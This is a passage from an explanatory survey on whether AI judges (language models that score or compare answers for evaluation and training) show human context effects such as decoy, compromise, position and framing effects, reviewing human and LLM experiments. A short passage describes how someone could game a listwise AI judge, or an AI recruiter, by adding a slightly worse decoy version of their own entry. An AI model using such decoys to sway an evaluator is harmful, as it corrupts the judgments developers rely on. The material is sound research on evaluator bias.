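# Do AI judges inherit human context effects when giving feedback?

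## What AI judges do and what context effects are

An AI judge is a language model that scores, compares or ranks answers written by people or by other language models. (A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, which lets it write.) A developer gives the judge a question, one or more answers and instructions about what makes an answer good, and takes its output as the verdict. Developers use the verdicts to compare systems, check what a system has produced and train new models. Much of the appeal is that AI judges cost less than human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study of training with AI feedback, estimates that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

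A context effect is a change in a choice or score caused by the surrounding options, their order or the wording, while the judged item stays the same. These effects are well known in human judgement, which AI judges replace. For example, people change their minds about two products when a third appears on the shelf, or when someone describes the same facts in different words. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and often from ratings that people gave, so they may show the same effects.

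### Three forms of judging

In pointwise judging, the model sees one answer alone and scores it, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it chooses between two answers. In listwise judging, it ranks three or more answers or picks the best.

The form of judging limits which context effects can occur. If the prompt contains a single answer, no other answer can influence the score, though the wording of the instructions still can. With two answers, their order can also affect the judgment. Most of the classic human experiments depend on a third option, which only listwise judging can include.

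How the developer reads the verdict also matters. The judge can write a sentence declaring the first answer better, or the developer can look at the probabilities the model gives to "1" and "2" as its next word. Lee and colleagues used the probabilities, because a split of 60 to 40 carries more information than the winner alone. Probabilities also help researchers study context effects, because they can show the preferred answer falling from 60 to 52 percent even though it still wins.

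### From verdicts to a trained model

AI feedback consists of preference labels or scores from an AI judge that replace human labels in training. Lee and colleagues use a fairly typical pipeline.

Collecting AI feedback starts with a set of prompts, each with two candidate answers. Developers usually sample the answers from a model, but Lee and colleagues took theirs from existing datasets, including one of paired summaries of Reddit posts. The judge, a large model from Google's PaLM 2 family, received instructions, the post and both summaries. In one version of the prompt, it wrote out its reasoning about their quality before giving its probabilities for "1" and "2". The researchers found that the order of the summaries affected the verdict, especially with smaller judges, so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

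Next comes the reward model, a separate model that learns from these labels to give any single answer a score. The usual link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer A has one score r(A), and the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Rearranged, this makes the log-odds of a win equal to the difference of the two scores:

log [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = r(A) − r(B).

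A gap of 0 means that A and B are equally likely to win, a gap of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the judge's labels. If the only evidence about a pair were a label of 60 to 40, the best-fitting gap would be log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

In the last step, the policy (the model in training, seen as a distribution over answers) writes new answers, the reward model scores them in place of the judge, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers like the ones that scored well. So the judge influences the policy only through the reward model trained on its judgments.

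Lee and colleagues also tried a shortcut without a reward model. The judge rates each fresh answer from 1 to 10 during training itself. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, each weighted by the probability the judge gives it, and then rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

s = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10).

This removes a training stage, but it replaces pairwise judging with pointwise judging, which changes the kinds of context effect that can influence the reward.

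Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI feedback to those from the untreated baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human feedback. When they compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often. These results don't show whether AI judges share human context effects, because two sets of labels can be equally useful overall whether their distortions are the same or different.

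### What a chooser without context effects would do

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one score, whatever else is in the prompt. That builds in a strong assumption, which the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce stated in 1959 as the independence of irrelevant alternatives: the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, write it like this. For any options x and y, and any two choice sets A and B that contain both,

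P(x | A) / P(y | A) = P(x | B) / P(y | B).

One family of choice models with a random element obeys this rule, the Luce model, also known as multinomial logit. Every option has a fixed value v, and its share of the choices is

P(x | C) = exp(v(x)) / [sum of exp(v(y)) over all y in C].

With only two options in the set, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Regularity is a weaker requirement than independence. It requires only that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one (P(x | larger set) ≤ P(x | smaller set)). Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) point out in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* that any violation of regularity also violates independence, but independence can fail while regularity holds. Independence implies regularity because, if the odds among the existing options stay fixed, a new option must take share from all of them in proportion,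 so none of their shares can rise.

Suppose a judge chooses each of two answers, a target and a competitor, half the time, and we then add a third answer.

| Situation | Target | Competitor | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | 50% | 50% | none |
| Third answer added, both rules hold | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Third answer added, only independence fails | 48% | 42% | 10% |
| Third answer added, both rules fail | 58% | 40% | 2% |

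In the last row, the judge almost never picks the third answer, yet the target's share rises from 50% to 58%, and its odds against the competitor rise from 1 to 1.45. No single pair of Bradley–Terry scores can fit both the two-answer and three-answer verdicts, even though neither the target nor the competitor has changed. The two-answer verdicts require a gap of zero between their scores, while the three-answer verdicts require a gap of log(1.45), or about 0.37.

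### Five context effects and the human studies behind them

The last row of the table is an attraction effect: an option gains votes when someone adds a third option that is worse than it in every respect but not worse than its rival in every respect. The inferior third option is the decoy. (In practice researchers let the decoy tie with the target on one attribute.)

Luce wrote in 1977 that regularity, the rule that adding an option never makes people more likely to choose an existing one, was the only general property of choice that experiments had not refuted. Then Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets, each described by two attributes. One beer, the target, cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50; the other cost $2.60 and had a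 rating of 70. A decoy at $1.80 with a rating of 40 was worse than the target but cheaper than the other beer. Across the six categories, adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. The students picked the decoy only about 2% of the time.

Even the founding study has no single number for the size of the human effect, because the results varied considerably around the average. Decoys that extended the range of the target's weak attribute, as in the beer example, raised the target's share of choices by about 13 points. Those that added another level to its strong attribute raised it by only 4. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference between the two sessions was just 3 points, which Huber and colleagues attributed to students repeating their earlier answers.

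In a compromise effect, an option is chosen more often when an added option makes it the middle one. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested this with 372 students. Students choosing a calculator had to trade off the number of functions against the risk of repair. A model with 16 functions drew 48% of choices as the middle option but 26% at the edge of the set. Over all the products, an option's share of choices was 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and the gain was statistically significant in 9 of 11 cases. For two of the products, calculator batteries and apartments, the students read about an extreme option that they could not choose. The effect still occurred. One calculator battery drew 66% of choices when the unavailable battery put it in the middle and 40% when it did not.

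Simonson proposed that people unsure of their own preferences look for a choice they can justify, and that an option is easier to justify if it is better than a decoy or sits in the middle. He told half of the students that the class would evaluate their choices. This strengthened the attraction effect by about 17 points on his measure but left the compromise effect nearly unchanged, which only partly supports the theory. The theory is relevant to AI judges because many of them write a justification before they give a verdict. Only an experiment can show whether writing the justification strengthens or weakens context effects in a language model.

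In a similarity effect, by contrast, an added option takes votes mostly from the option it resembles. The original example is a 1960 thought experiment by the economist Gérard Debreu, quoted in full in *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019). A listener chooses a Debussy recording over a Beethoven recording with probability 3/5. A second recording of the same Beethoven symphony is then added, with the same orchestra but another conductor, and the listener is indifferent between the two Beethovens. Luce's rule puts the probability of Debussy at 3/7, because the odds are now 3 to 2 to 2, but it seems absurd that a near-copy of the Beethoven should turn a listener away from Debussy. One would expect Debussy to stay at 3/5 and the Beethovens to split the rest, and later experiments on comparable choices supported this. Independence then fails, because the odds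 of Debussy against the first Beethoven go from 3:2 to 3:1, but regularity still holds. AI judges can easily face a similar choice, since several samples from one model may include two answers that say almost the same thing.

A judge shows a position effect when its verdict depends on where an answer appears in the prompt. In the best-known human counterpart, interviewers posing as consumer researchers in a shop showed 52 passersby four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was of the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part. It is unclear why people favored the right side, but perhaps shoppers are used to looking at everything before they choose. Choosing stockings is also rather different from judging two essays,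 so human annotators doing the same task are a better comparison for an AI judge.

A framing effect is a change in a verdict caused by putting the same facts or question in different but logically equivalent words. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although the outcomes were the same. A simple analogue for an AI judge is to ask which of two answers is worse instead of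 which is better.

### How robust is the attraction effect in people?

The attraction effect is the most disputed of the five. The dispute matters for comparing AI judges with people, because a model cannot inherit an effect that people do not show, or show only in a special kind of task.

Two papers challenged the standard view in 2014. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies in which people could taste or see the options, or had them described in words rather than numbers, and none of the studies produced an attraction effect. In one, visitors tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and adding a watered-down grape drink cut the share of the normal grape from 53% to 39%. An attraction effect would have raised that share, though the fall was only borderline statistically significant.

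Their most telling experiments kept the options the same and changed only how they were presented. When people saw the winning probabilities as numbers, adding a decoy doubled the share choosing a risky gamble from 14% to 28%. When they saw the same probabilities as shaded areas on a wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. A second set of gambles gave the same pattern (21% to 37% with numbers, 34% to 35% with wheels). The effect was real, but it seemed to depend on showing the probabilities as numbers.

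Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the effect across 23 product classes and got 11 reliable effects, significantly fewer than expected from the studies' statistical power. Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, break these attempts down by format. The effect was significant in 24% of the 37 scenarios with purely numerical descriptions, compared with about 4% of the 54 with verbal or pictorial ones. Numerical descriptions evidently help, but about three-quarters of those attempts failed too, so numerical format alone cannot explain when the effect appears.

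Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same year. According to Rath and colleagues' summary, the reply lists conditions that can suppress the effect: people already have a strong preference between the two main options, they fail to notice that the decoy is inferior, they differ in how they weigh the attributes, or they have strong feelings about the decoy itself. On this view, at least one of these conditions was present in many of the failed replications. That is plausible for the diluted Kool-Aid, which may have put people off grape. But a long enough list of conditions can explain away any failure. A team led by Trendl therefore tested the effect in 2021 with films as the options, took care to avoid every condition on the list, and found an effect of precisely zero.

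Rath and colleagues think the list should include another condition, that the decoy nearly always loses to the target in a direct comparison but roughly ties with the competitor. A decoy can be inferior only to the target when people compare attribute by attribute, yet lose to both options when they judge each as a whole. Take two rectangles, one 10 units wide and 5 high, the other 5 wide and 10 high, with a decoy 10 wide and 4 high. Someone who compares areas sees 50, 50 and 40, so the decoy loses to both rectangles and favours neither. Rath and colleagues designed star-shaped figures with a much stronger asymmetry between target and competitor and got a clear attraction effect, while rectangles in the same triangular layout gave none overall. Researchers can check this condition in advance by testing the options in pairs. The effect is still hard to produce in visual tasks, though. *Perceptual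 Decoys Do Not Reliably Bias Choice*, a preprint from November 2025, reports no reliable effect among 50 people who each completed 400 trials.

Evidence from real purchases is more favourable. Kato and colleagues worked with a Japanese site where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. They encouraged randomly selected artists to add a decoy plan, which cost more than an existing plan but offered nothing extra, and sales rose. Sales are a looser measure than shares, though, because a devoted fan might buy the expensive plan just to support the artist. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, published in August 2025, used records of wine purchases in shops. When two wines were evenly matched, customers leaned towards one that was clearly better than other available bottles, and were indifferent when neither was. This evidence is suggestive, because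 the study was not a controlled test and the researchers had to infer which bottles each customer had been choosing among.

The decoy effect looks real in people, but it depends on format. It is most reliable when a few numbers describe each option and the decoy is obviously worse, and much less reliable when people read descriptions or look at pictures. Researchers have run numerical decoy tests on language models, but AI judges mostly read prose. For ordinary written answers, the human effect may be close to zero, and if so, a judge with a strong decoy effect would be departing from human behaviour.

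### What "inherit" could mean

To say that AI judges inherit human context effects can mean at least three things, and each calls for a different test.

The weakest claim is that a change of context moves the judge's verdict in the same direction as it moves people's. The shoppers favoured the last pair of stockings, so if they are the standard, a judge that favours the first answer it reads has a position effect but fails this test.

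Testing whether the effects are similar in size is harder. People and models must judge the same items in the same format, because the human figures vary so much with the set-up. Huber and colleagues' decoys added between 4 and 13 points, depending on their position. Even matched figures can be hard to compare, because a 60–40 split among students can come from 60 who firmly want one beer and 40 who firmly want the other, while the same split in a model's output comes from a single system. A ten-point shift could therefore mean that a few people changed their minds or that one judge became a little less certain.

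The strongest claim is that human data causes the effect, through either the text a model learned from or the ratings that shaped it afterwards. Showing that a model's judgments shift in the same direction as people's does little to establish this. Rath and colleagues list reports of the attraction effect in domestic cats, hummingbirds, frogs, honeybees and slime moulds, none of which learned it from people. Perhaps many systems that choose by comparing options develop it on their own. When a model is tested on a famous experiment, such as the disease problem, which has been in print since 1981, it may reproduce the human pattern by repeating the published result. That would be a kind of inheritance from human data, but little evidence of how the model will judge an unfamiliar pair of answers.

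To find out what causes a context effect in an AI judge, researchers have to change the training data and measure whether the effect changes. One way is to compare versions of the same model before and after training on human ratings, using items that the model cannot have seen. Another is to train otherwise identical models on labels with and without the human distortion. If the effect appears only in models trained on data with the distortion, that is strong evidence that they inherited it. If the effect was present before training on the ratings, or appears in models trained on both sets of labels, those ratings did not introduce it.

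## Experiments with options described by a few attributes

The simplest way to test a language model for human context effects is to give it the task psychologists give people. Researchers describe two options by two attributes, with each option better on one of them, and record how often the model picks each. They then add a third option and count again. The model usually plays a recruiter or a shopper. It doesn't grade answers, so these experiments test the models that developers use as AI judges but provide only indirect evidence about their judging.

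### A language model as recruiter

In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two long-superseded OpenAI models, act as recruiters. Itzhak and colleagues had already found an attraction effect in models choosing products by price and quality, while studying how tuning changes such biases. In hiring, an inferior candidate can easily end up on the list, for instance when a database holds someone's old CV alongside the new one.

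The experiment covered six occupations: software developer, welder, mechanical engineer, social psychologist, house cleaner and nurse. Each job required two qualifications, and the prompt told the model that they were equally important. These were the candidates for the nursing job:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years | 9 years |
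| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years | 7 years |

The target and the competitor have the same two numbers of years, but in opposite columns, so a recruiter who follows the instructions has no reason to prefer either. The decoy has one year less of each kind of experience than the target. Compared with the competitor, it has four years less of one kind but two years more of the other. When one qualification was a degree, the target had a PhD and 3 years of experience, the competitor had a bachelor's degree and 6 years, and the decoy had a master's degree and 2 years.

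Valkanova and Yordanov measured the effect as the change in the target's share when the decoy joins the list:

effect = P(target | target, competitor, decoy) − P(target | target, competitor).

This is a demanding measure, because any positive value violates regularity.

Both models tended to favour certain list positions and letters, so the researchers ran all six orders of the candidates and averaged the results. They could read the probability of each letter directly from GPT-3.5. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so they collected 100 answers for each order, or 600 in all. The models had to reply with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning first.

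The target's share rose in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in every occupation except mechanical engineer with GPT-4. The effect was larger on average in GPT-4, the more capable model.

The decoy's effect varied greatly with the order of the candidates, which the averages don't show. In any given order, GPT-4 often chose the same candidate nearly every time. When the nurses appeared in the order decoy, competitor, target, the target's probability of being chosen went from close to zero without the decoy to almost one with it. An average shift can therefore come from a complete reversal in some orders and little change in others. A judge that sees each set of answers only once, in one order, would usually show either a reversal or little change, rather than the average shift.

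The target's baseline share, before any decoy appeared, was also sometimes far from 50%, even though the candidates mirrored each other. Valkanova and Yordanov suggest that always listing the two qualifications in the same order might have contributed.

### Moving the decoy around

Testing a decoy with only one set of values gives weak evidence, because the target could gain for some reason unrelated to dominance. Valkanova and Yordanov therefore gave the third candidate every combination of values, from 1 to 8 years on each scale or from a certificate to a postdoc. When the third candidate was better than the target or the competitor, they made that candidate ineligible by removing the work permit. Psychologists call such an option a phantom decoy. People who see one tend to favour the available option that it resembles and is better than.

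The resulting maps fit the attraction effect well. A decoy that was worse in every respect than only one of the two candidates helped that candidate, while a decoy worse than both had little influence. Because the winner depended on the decoy's position on the map, the models were not merely reacting to a longer list or an extra letter. The phantom decoys also tended to help the candidate they beat, but less consistently.

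The maps also explain the result for the mechanical engineer. When the researchers gave the decoy the same degree as the target, the target's share rose significantly in GPT-4 for this role too. In general, the effect with degrees was strongest when the decoy and target had the same one, while the effect with years of experience was strongest when the decoy was worse on both scales. GPT-3.5 responded to decoys in a fairly narrow region of the map, whereas the effect in GPT-4 covered a wider area and varied more in size.

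A recruiter could produce this pattern by ranking the candidates on each qualification and adding up the ranks. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026), a paper on the theory of choice, proves that a chooser of this general kind, who may also pay more attention to one attribute than another, can show an attraction effect. A recruiter who added up the years instead would get 9, 9 and 7, so the decoy would favour neither nurse, as with Rath and colleagues' rectangles.

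The nurses make it easy to see why. With two candidates, give 2 points for first place on a qualification and 1 for second. Both nurses get 3. With three candidates, give 3, 2 and 1:

- The competitor comes first in clinical decision-making and last in patient care, for 3 + 1 = 4 points.
- The target comes second and first, for 2 + 3 = 5.
- The decoy comes last and second, for 1 + 2 = 3.

The decoy breaks the tie by pushing the competitor down to third place in patient care without lowering the target's rank on either scale. A candidate worse than both nurses on both scales would leave them tied at 5 points each, which agrees with the maps.

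However, ranking cannot fully explain the results. Adding a phantom nurse with 4 years of clinical decision-making and 7 of patient care to the ranking leaves the target with 3 points and the competitor with 4. The target should therefore lose ground, but the maps suggest that it gains. The experiment doesn't show that either model ranks options internally, but the arithmetic shows that comparing options attribute by attribute can produce an attraction effect without any human example to copy.

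### Irrelevant details and a warning

Valkanova and Yordanov also ran a test in which they changed "their" to "his" or "her" in the candidates' descriptions. The target and the competitor had opposite genders, and the decoy could have either. With GPT-3.5, the decoy was significantly more effective when its gender matched the target's. Male targets gained from almost any decoy, but in two occupations a male decoy lowered the chances of the female target, who was better qualified. Earlier research on human recruiters also found that male decoys help male candidates more than female ones. With GPT-4, matching the decoy's gender to the target's made no significant difference on average. Gender did not change the effect in three of the six occupations tested with it. In the other three, the decoy worked better when its gender matched both the target's and the one that dominates the occupation.

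A shared pronoun is irrelevant to two candidates' qualifications, but it can make them look more alike and so easier to compare. Headings, length and stock phrases could do the same for answers written by language models. If resemblance strengthens the decoy effect in general, two answers with the same layout might affect how each other is judged more than their content warrants. However, the evidence covers only six occupations and one pronoun, which is a narrow basis for generalising.

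The researchers also tried to reduce the bias by adding a long warning to the prompt. It defined the decoy effect, worked through an example with two interpreters and a decoy, and recommended comparing candidates in pairs and ignoring anyone whom another candidate beats on every qualification. The warning produced no significant change in either model. With GPT-4, it reduced or even reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists, but slightly increased it in other occupations. Four versions of the recruiter's role, from a single short sentence to a paragraph about impartiality, made no significant difference either.

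These tests compared only six occupations, so they could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The models also had to answer immediately with one letter, so they had no room to follow the advice. A judge that writes out pairwise comparisons before deciding might benefit more from the same warning.

The nurses were designed to be equally good, so preferring one of them was not an error in itself. But Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit the preference by submitting a real CV together with a fake, slightly worse one. A developer might be able to exploit a listwise AI judge in the same way by entering a strong answer and a weaker version of it, provided the weaker version still beat the rival in some respect.

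### Comparing models with people on the same task

Valkanova and Yordanov had no human group, so their results can show that the effects run in the same direction as in people, but not that they are the same size. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a matched test with 501 people and their 501 digital twins. Each twin was a language model that received one person's answers to more than 500 questions and then tried to answer new questions as that person would. The people and twins chose among printers, televisions and telephone plans described by price and quality. Each chose once between two options, once with an attraction decoy added, and once with an added option that put the target in the middle. The researchers wrote the options for the study, so the model could not have seen them in training.

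The people showed a significant attraction effect, but the twins' estimated effect was slightly negative and not significant. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that language models automatically reproduce the human effect. An important weakness is that the twins picked the target far more often overall than the people did, and such a strong prior preference leaves little room for a decoy to increase the target's share of choices. Imitating a particular person is also a different task from deciding which option is best, and the twins matched their human counterpart's choice between two options only 58% of the time.

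A 2024 experiment found the opposite contrast. People and language models rated the credibility of the same medical pages, and the decoy effect was more widespread among the models. This task is closer to what an AI judge does, since the pages contained ordinary prose and the raters gave scores. However, the results cannot be compared directly with those from the nurses, because the scores were credibility ratings, not shares of choices.

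One matched comparison found the effect in people but not in models, and the other found more of it in models than in people. The tasks differ in so many ways that the disagreement is hard to interpret, but it does show that models are not consistently more or less prone to the effect than people.

### More recent evidence on dominated options

Other work from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms that adding a dominated option can change a model's choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested models against six conditions that economists place on consistent preferences. Models did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding a strictly dominated third option shifted the log-odds between the original two, by amounts that varied enormously between models. A shift towards either original option violates independence, but it is an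 attraction effect only if it favours the option that dominates the third.

The direction is clearer in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), which used language models to simulate travellers choosing a road. The researchers fitted a standard traffic model to the travellers' choices between two roads, then added a third road and compared the predictions with the new choices. In two of the three settings, almost nobody took the third road (2% and 1%), yet the road that dominated it gained share beyond what the standard model predicted. In the remaining setting, the third road drew 49% of travellers, so it was a serious rival and not a decoy. The choices developed over repeated rounds of learning, so this is a less clean test than asking a model once about two nurses.

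Decoys also seem to work when a model shops through a graphical interface, as people do online. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Bösch in which a decoy systematically influenced which products these agents chose. The effect evidently does not depend on presenting the options as a labelled list.

### The evidence on compromise is thin

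A model could easily show one of the attraction and compromise effects without the other, although psychologists usually study them together and both involve a third option. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* proves that its rank-adding chooser, who can show an attraction effect, can never make the middle option the most popular.

The points system from the nursing example shows the reason. Let w be the weight on the first attribute and 1 − w the weight on the second. One extreme option is first on the first attribute and last on the second, the other extreme is the reverse, and the middle option is second on both. Their scores are

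first extreme: 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w

second extreme: w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 2w

middle: 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2.

The middle option beats the first extreme only if the weight w is below one half, and the second only if w is above one half, so it can never beat both. At exactly one half all three options tie, and at any other weight one of the extremes wins. A compromise effect therefore requires more than adding up ranks, such as an extra penalty for ranking last on an attribute.

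Few experiments have looked for that in language models. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran 30,000 tests of 30 biases on 20 models. They chose the biases by how often management publications mention them, and neither attraction nor compromise was included. Most of the 30 followed the human pattern, but the preference for the status quo was strongly reversed on average, with models favouring change, so it isn't safe to assume that an untested bias would follow the human pattern. In *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, Xie, Huang and Busemeyer did test GPT models for compromise, along with attraction, similarity and repulsion (the reverse of attraction).

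The most suggestive positive evidence comes from Valkanova and Yordanov's decoy maps. If the third nurse has 1 year of clinical decision-making and 8 of patient care, all three candidates have 9 years in total, and the target, with 3 and 6, is in the middle. GPT-4 chose the target more often in this case. When the third candidate was in the middle instead, the target's share fell markedly. This pattern was much weaker in GPT-3.5.

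A similarity effect cannot explain the target's gain. It would have reduced the target's votes, because the new nurse is much more similar to the target than to the competitor. A preference for balanced candidates does not explain the gain either, since 3 and 6 are as balanced as 6 and 3. The target's position relative to the others did change. Still, Valkanova and Yordanov noticed this pattern while exploring maps built to study attraction. They call it a strong indication but did not test it separately.

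Peng and colleagues tested for the compromise effect and found the reverse in their twins, which chose the target significantly less often when an added option put it in the middle. The people in the study showed no compromise effect overall, though those who took longer to choose did. The twins' reversal therefore matches neither the people in that study nor the classic result.

The two sets of results conflict, and they come from different models, tasks and prompts. The current evidence doesn't establish whether language models generally show a compromise effect, let alone whether it is as strong as in people.

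### A test of the process behind the choice

A model's choices could shift in the same direction as people's for quite different reasons. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested this possibility with 12 models and about 140,000 shopping problems. Each problem offered a standard and a premium version of a product, with no third option. The context was a sentence or two about the shopping situation.

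The experiment follows a theory of human choice that has two steps. A shopper first recognises the kind of purchase, for example an indulgence or a practical necessity. That category then determines how much attention price and quality receive. If q is quality, p is price and the two weights are α(Q) and α(P), an option is worth

u = α(Q)·q − α(P)·p.

The shopper picks the premium version when the gain in quality, multiplied by the weight on quality, exceeds the extra price, multiplied by the weight on price. Thinking of jam as a treat should therefore make people care more about quality and less about price.

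To test this, the researchers wrote five pairs of cues. In one pair, the purchase was either a small reward or an ordinary practical buy, and in another, the shopper paid with either a gift card or money from a checking account. Under each cue, they varied the premium price and the quality description and measured how strongly each model responded to them.

The choices shifted as the theory predicts. All 12 models chose the premium version more often after an indulgent cue than after a practical one, and the average model did so more than twice as often. The reward cue had the largest effect (a 248% increase) and the gift card the smallest (36%). The cues mattered most when the product was neither clearly a treat nor clearly a necessity, and when the model had been unsure without a cue. The premium share was 49% when eight practical examples came before a neutral question, and 74% when eight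 indulgent examples did.

The weights on price and quality did not follow the theory. The researchers could measure how the weights changed for ten of the models, which gave 50 combinations of model and cue. In only 26% of these, the model became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts people will. In 62% just one of the two moved in the predicted direction, and in 12% neither did. The models all preferred lower prices and higher quality, so they weren't choosing at random, but the cue seems to have changed their choices in a way the theory doesn't describe. Sun and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms are distinct from human ones. That conclusion depends on the theory being right about people, because they took the human pattern from earlier research and did not give people the same questions.

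Sun and colleagues remark in their discussion that the frontier models in their sample were the most sensitive to context, but the supporting evidence is mixed. The cues had a larger average effect on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash than on Qwen 3 32B, a smaller open model. However, the first two reasoned before answering and Qwen did not, so size was not the only difference. Within model families, the largest Gemma was about three times as sensitive as the smallest, whereas the two largest Qwen models were less sensitive than the two smallest. Letting the Qwen models reason did not reduce the effect, and increased it in two of the four. Greater capability therefore doesn't reliably remove sensitivity to context, but testing whether it increases sensitivity would take a better comparison.

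It is also debatable how much of this sensitivity is a mistake. Someone who mentions a treat may want the better jam, and a helpful assistant should take that into account. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may be inferring what the user wants, which might explain the frontier models' behaviour. Adding a third nurse with less experience in everything gives no such hint about which of the other two the user would prefer, so decoy experiments provide cleaner evidence of a distortion.

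### The limits of two-attribute designs

Describing options by two numbers gives researchers control. A candidate with 3 and 6 years on the two attributes is clearly better than one with 2 and 5. Researchers can swap the target and the competitor, move the decoy one year at a time, and predict which candidate should benefit. This control let Valkanova and Yordanov distinguish the effect of a decoy from that of a candidate who was worse than everyone.

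Real answers don't come with a short list of attributes. An AI judge comparing two explanations of a tax rule has to decide how accurate, clear and complete each one is, and may weigh other qualities too. Readers may disagree about whether one explanation is worse than the other in every respect. Years of experience are also numerical, and people show the attraction effect most reliably when attributes are given as numbers.

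The options also start close to a tie, which probably exaggerates the effect. Sun and colleagues found that context mattered less the surer the models were without a cue. If decoys work the same way, a decoy that decides between two equally qualified nurses may have no effect when one answer is plainly better. But developers often use AI judges to compare answers from similar models, or several answers from the same model, and many of those pairs will be close.

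Decoys appear in textbooks and many articles on marketing, so a model may recognise the structure of the problem even when the options are new. Two other experiments by Peng and colleagues suggest that this familiarity matters. Both tested whether people stick with a default. One used the original wording of a well-known study of organ donation, in which people were more likely to be donors if they had to opt out than if they had to opt in. The twins reproduced the published effect strongly, but the people showed no significant effect. When the default was to be a donor, 88% of the twins chose to be one, compared with 61% of the people. The other experiment, on green electricity, used a slightly altered version of the published task. In that experiment, the people showed a large effect, but the twins showed no statistically significant effect.

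The twins' responses in the organ donation study seem to reflect knowledge of the expected result. The two experiments can't prove this because they differ in subject as well as wording, but a similar pattern appeared in a test of whether reminders about accuracy stop people from sharing false headlines. There, the twins responded as earlier publications would predict, and the people didn't. A model whose responses match the literature may therefore be a poor guide to how people behave now.

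New numbers reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Valkanova and Yordanov's maps are harder to explain by memory than an answer to a single famous question, because the model would have to apply what it remembered about the effect consistently across dozens of positions and six jobs. Their warning explained the decoy effect in full and the choices hardly changed, so if the models did recognise the experiment, that was not enough to make them immune to the effect.

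## Experiments that add or remove an answer

Researchers study context effects with real answers by changing which answers the judge sees together. They show a competing answer beside one the judge would otherwise score alone, replace the third answer in a set, or add a near-copy of an answer already there. These experiments are closer to what AI judges do in practice than experiments in which they choose between nurses, and their results on the effect of a third option are different.

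### From one answer to two

Showing a judge a second answer can change how much its verdict depends on features it should ignore. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this by having a language model rewrite answers to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing the facts. The rewrite changes the judged answer, so this isn't a pure context effect, but the context affects how far the change moves the verdict.

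The judges were four open models, a small and a large one from each of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. In the main test, they judged answers to 80 questions from MT-Bench, a standard test set that covers mathematics, writing and other subjects. Each judge compared two answers directly, in both orders, and also scored each answer alone from 1 to 7. The researchers then rewrote only the answer the judge had liked less and repeated the judgement. The rewrite reversed the preference in about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of comparisons based on separate scores. All three features had about the same effect, and the large models were no more resistant than the small ones.

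A more confident tone may improve an answer, so some of these reversals could be reasonable. A second test by Tripathi and colleagues made tone irrelevant. They wrote 400 prompts that combined a question with three formatting rules a program could check, such as using exactly three paragraphs, and told the judges to assess only whether an answer followed the rules. If two answers followed every rule and differed only in tone or style, the correct verdict was a tie. When the judges scored such answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. In direct comparisons, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt offered that option.

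The researchers also made answers that broke one, two or three of the rules and gave them an assertive tone. In direct comparisons, the large judges then picked the answer that followed the rules much less often, especially when the other answer broke only one or two. When they scored each answer separately, they were about as accurate as before.
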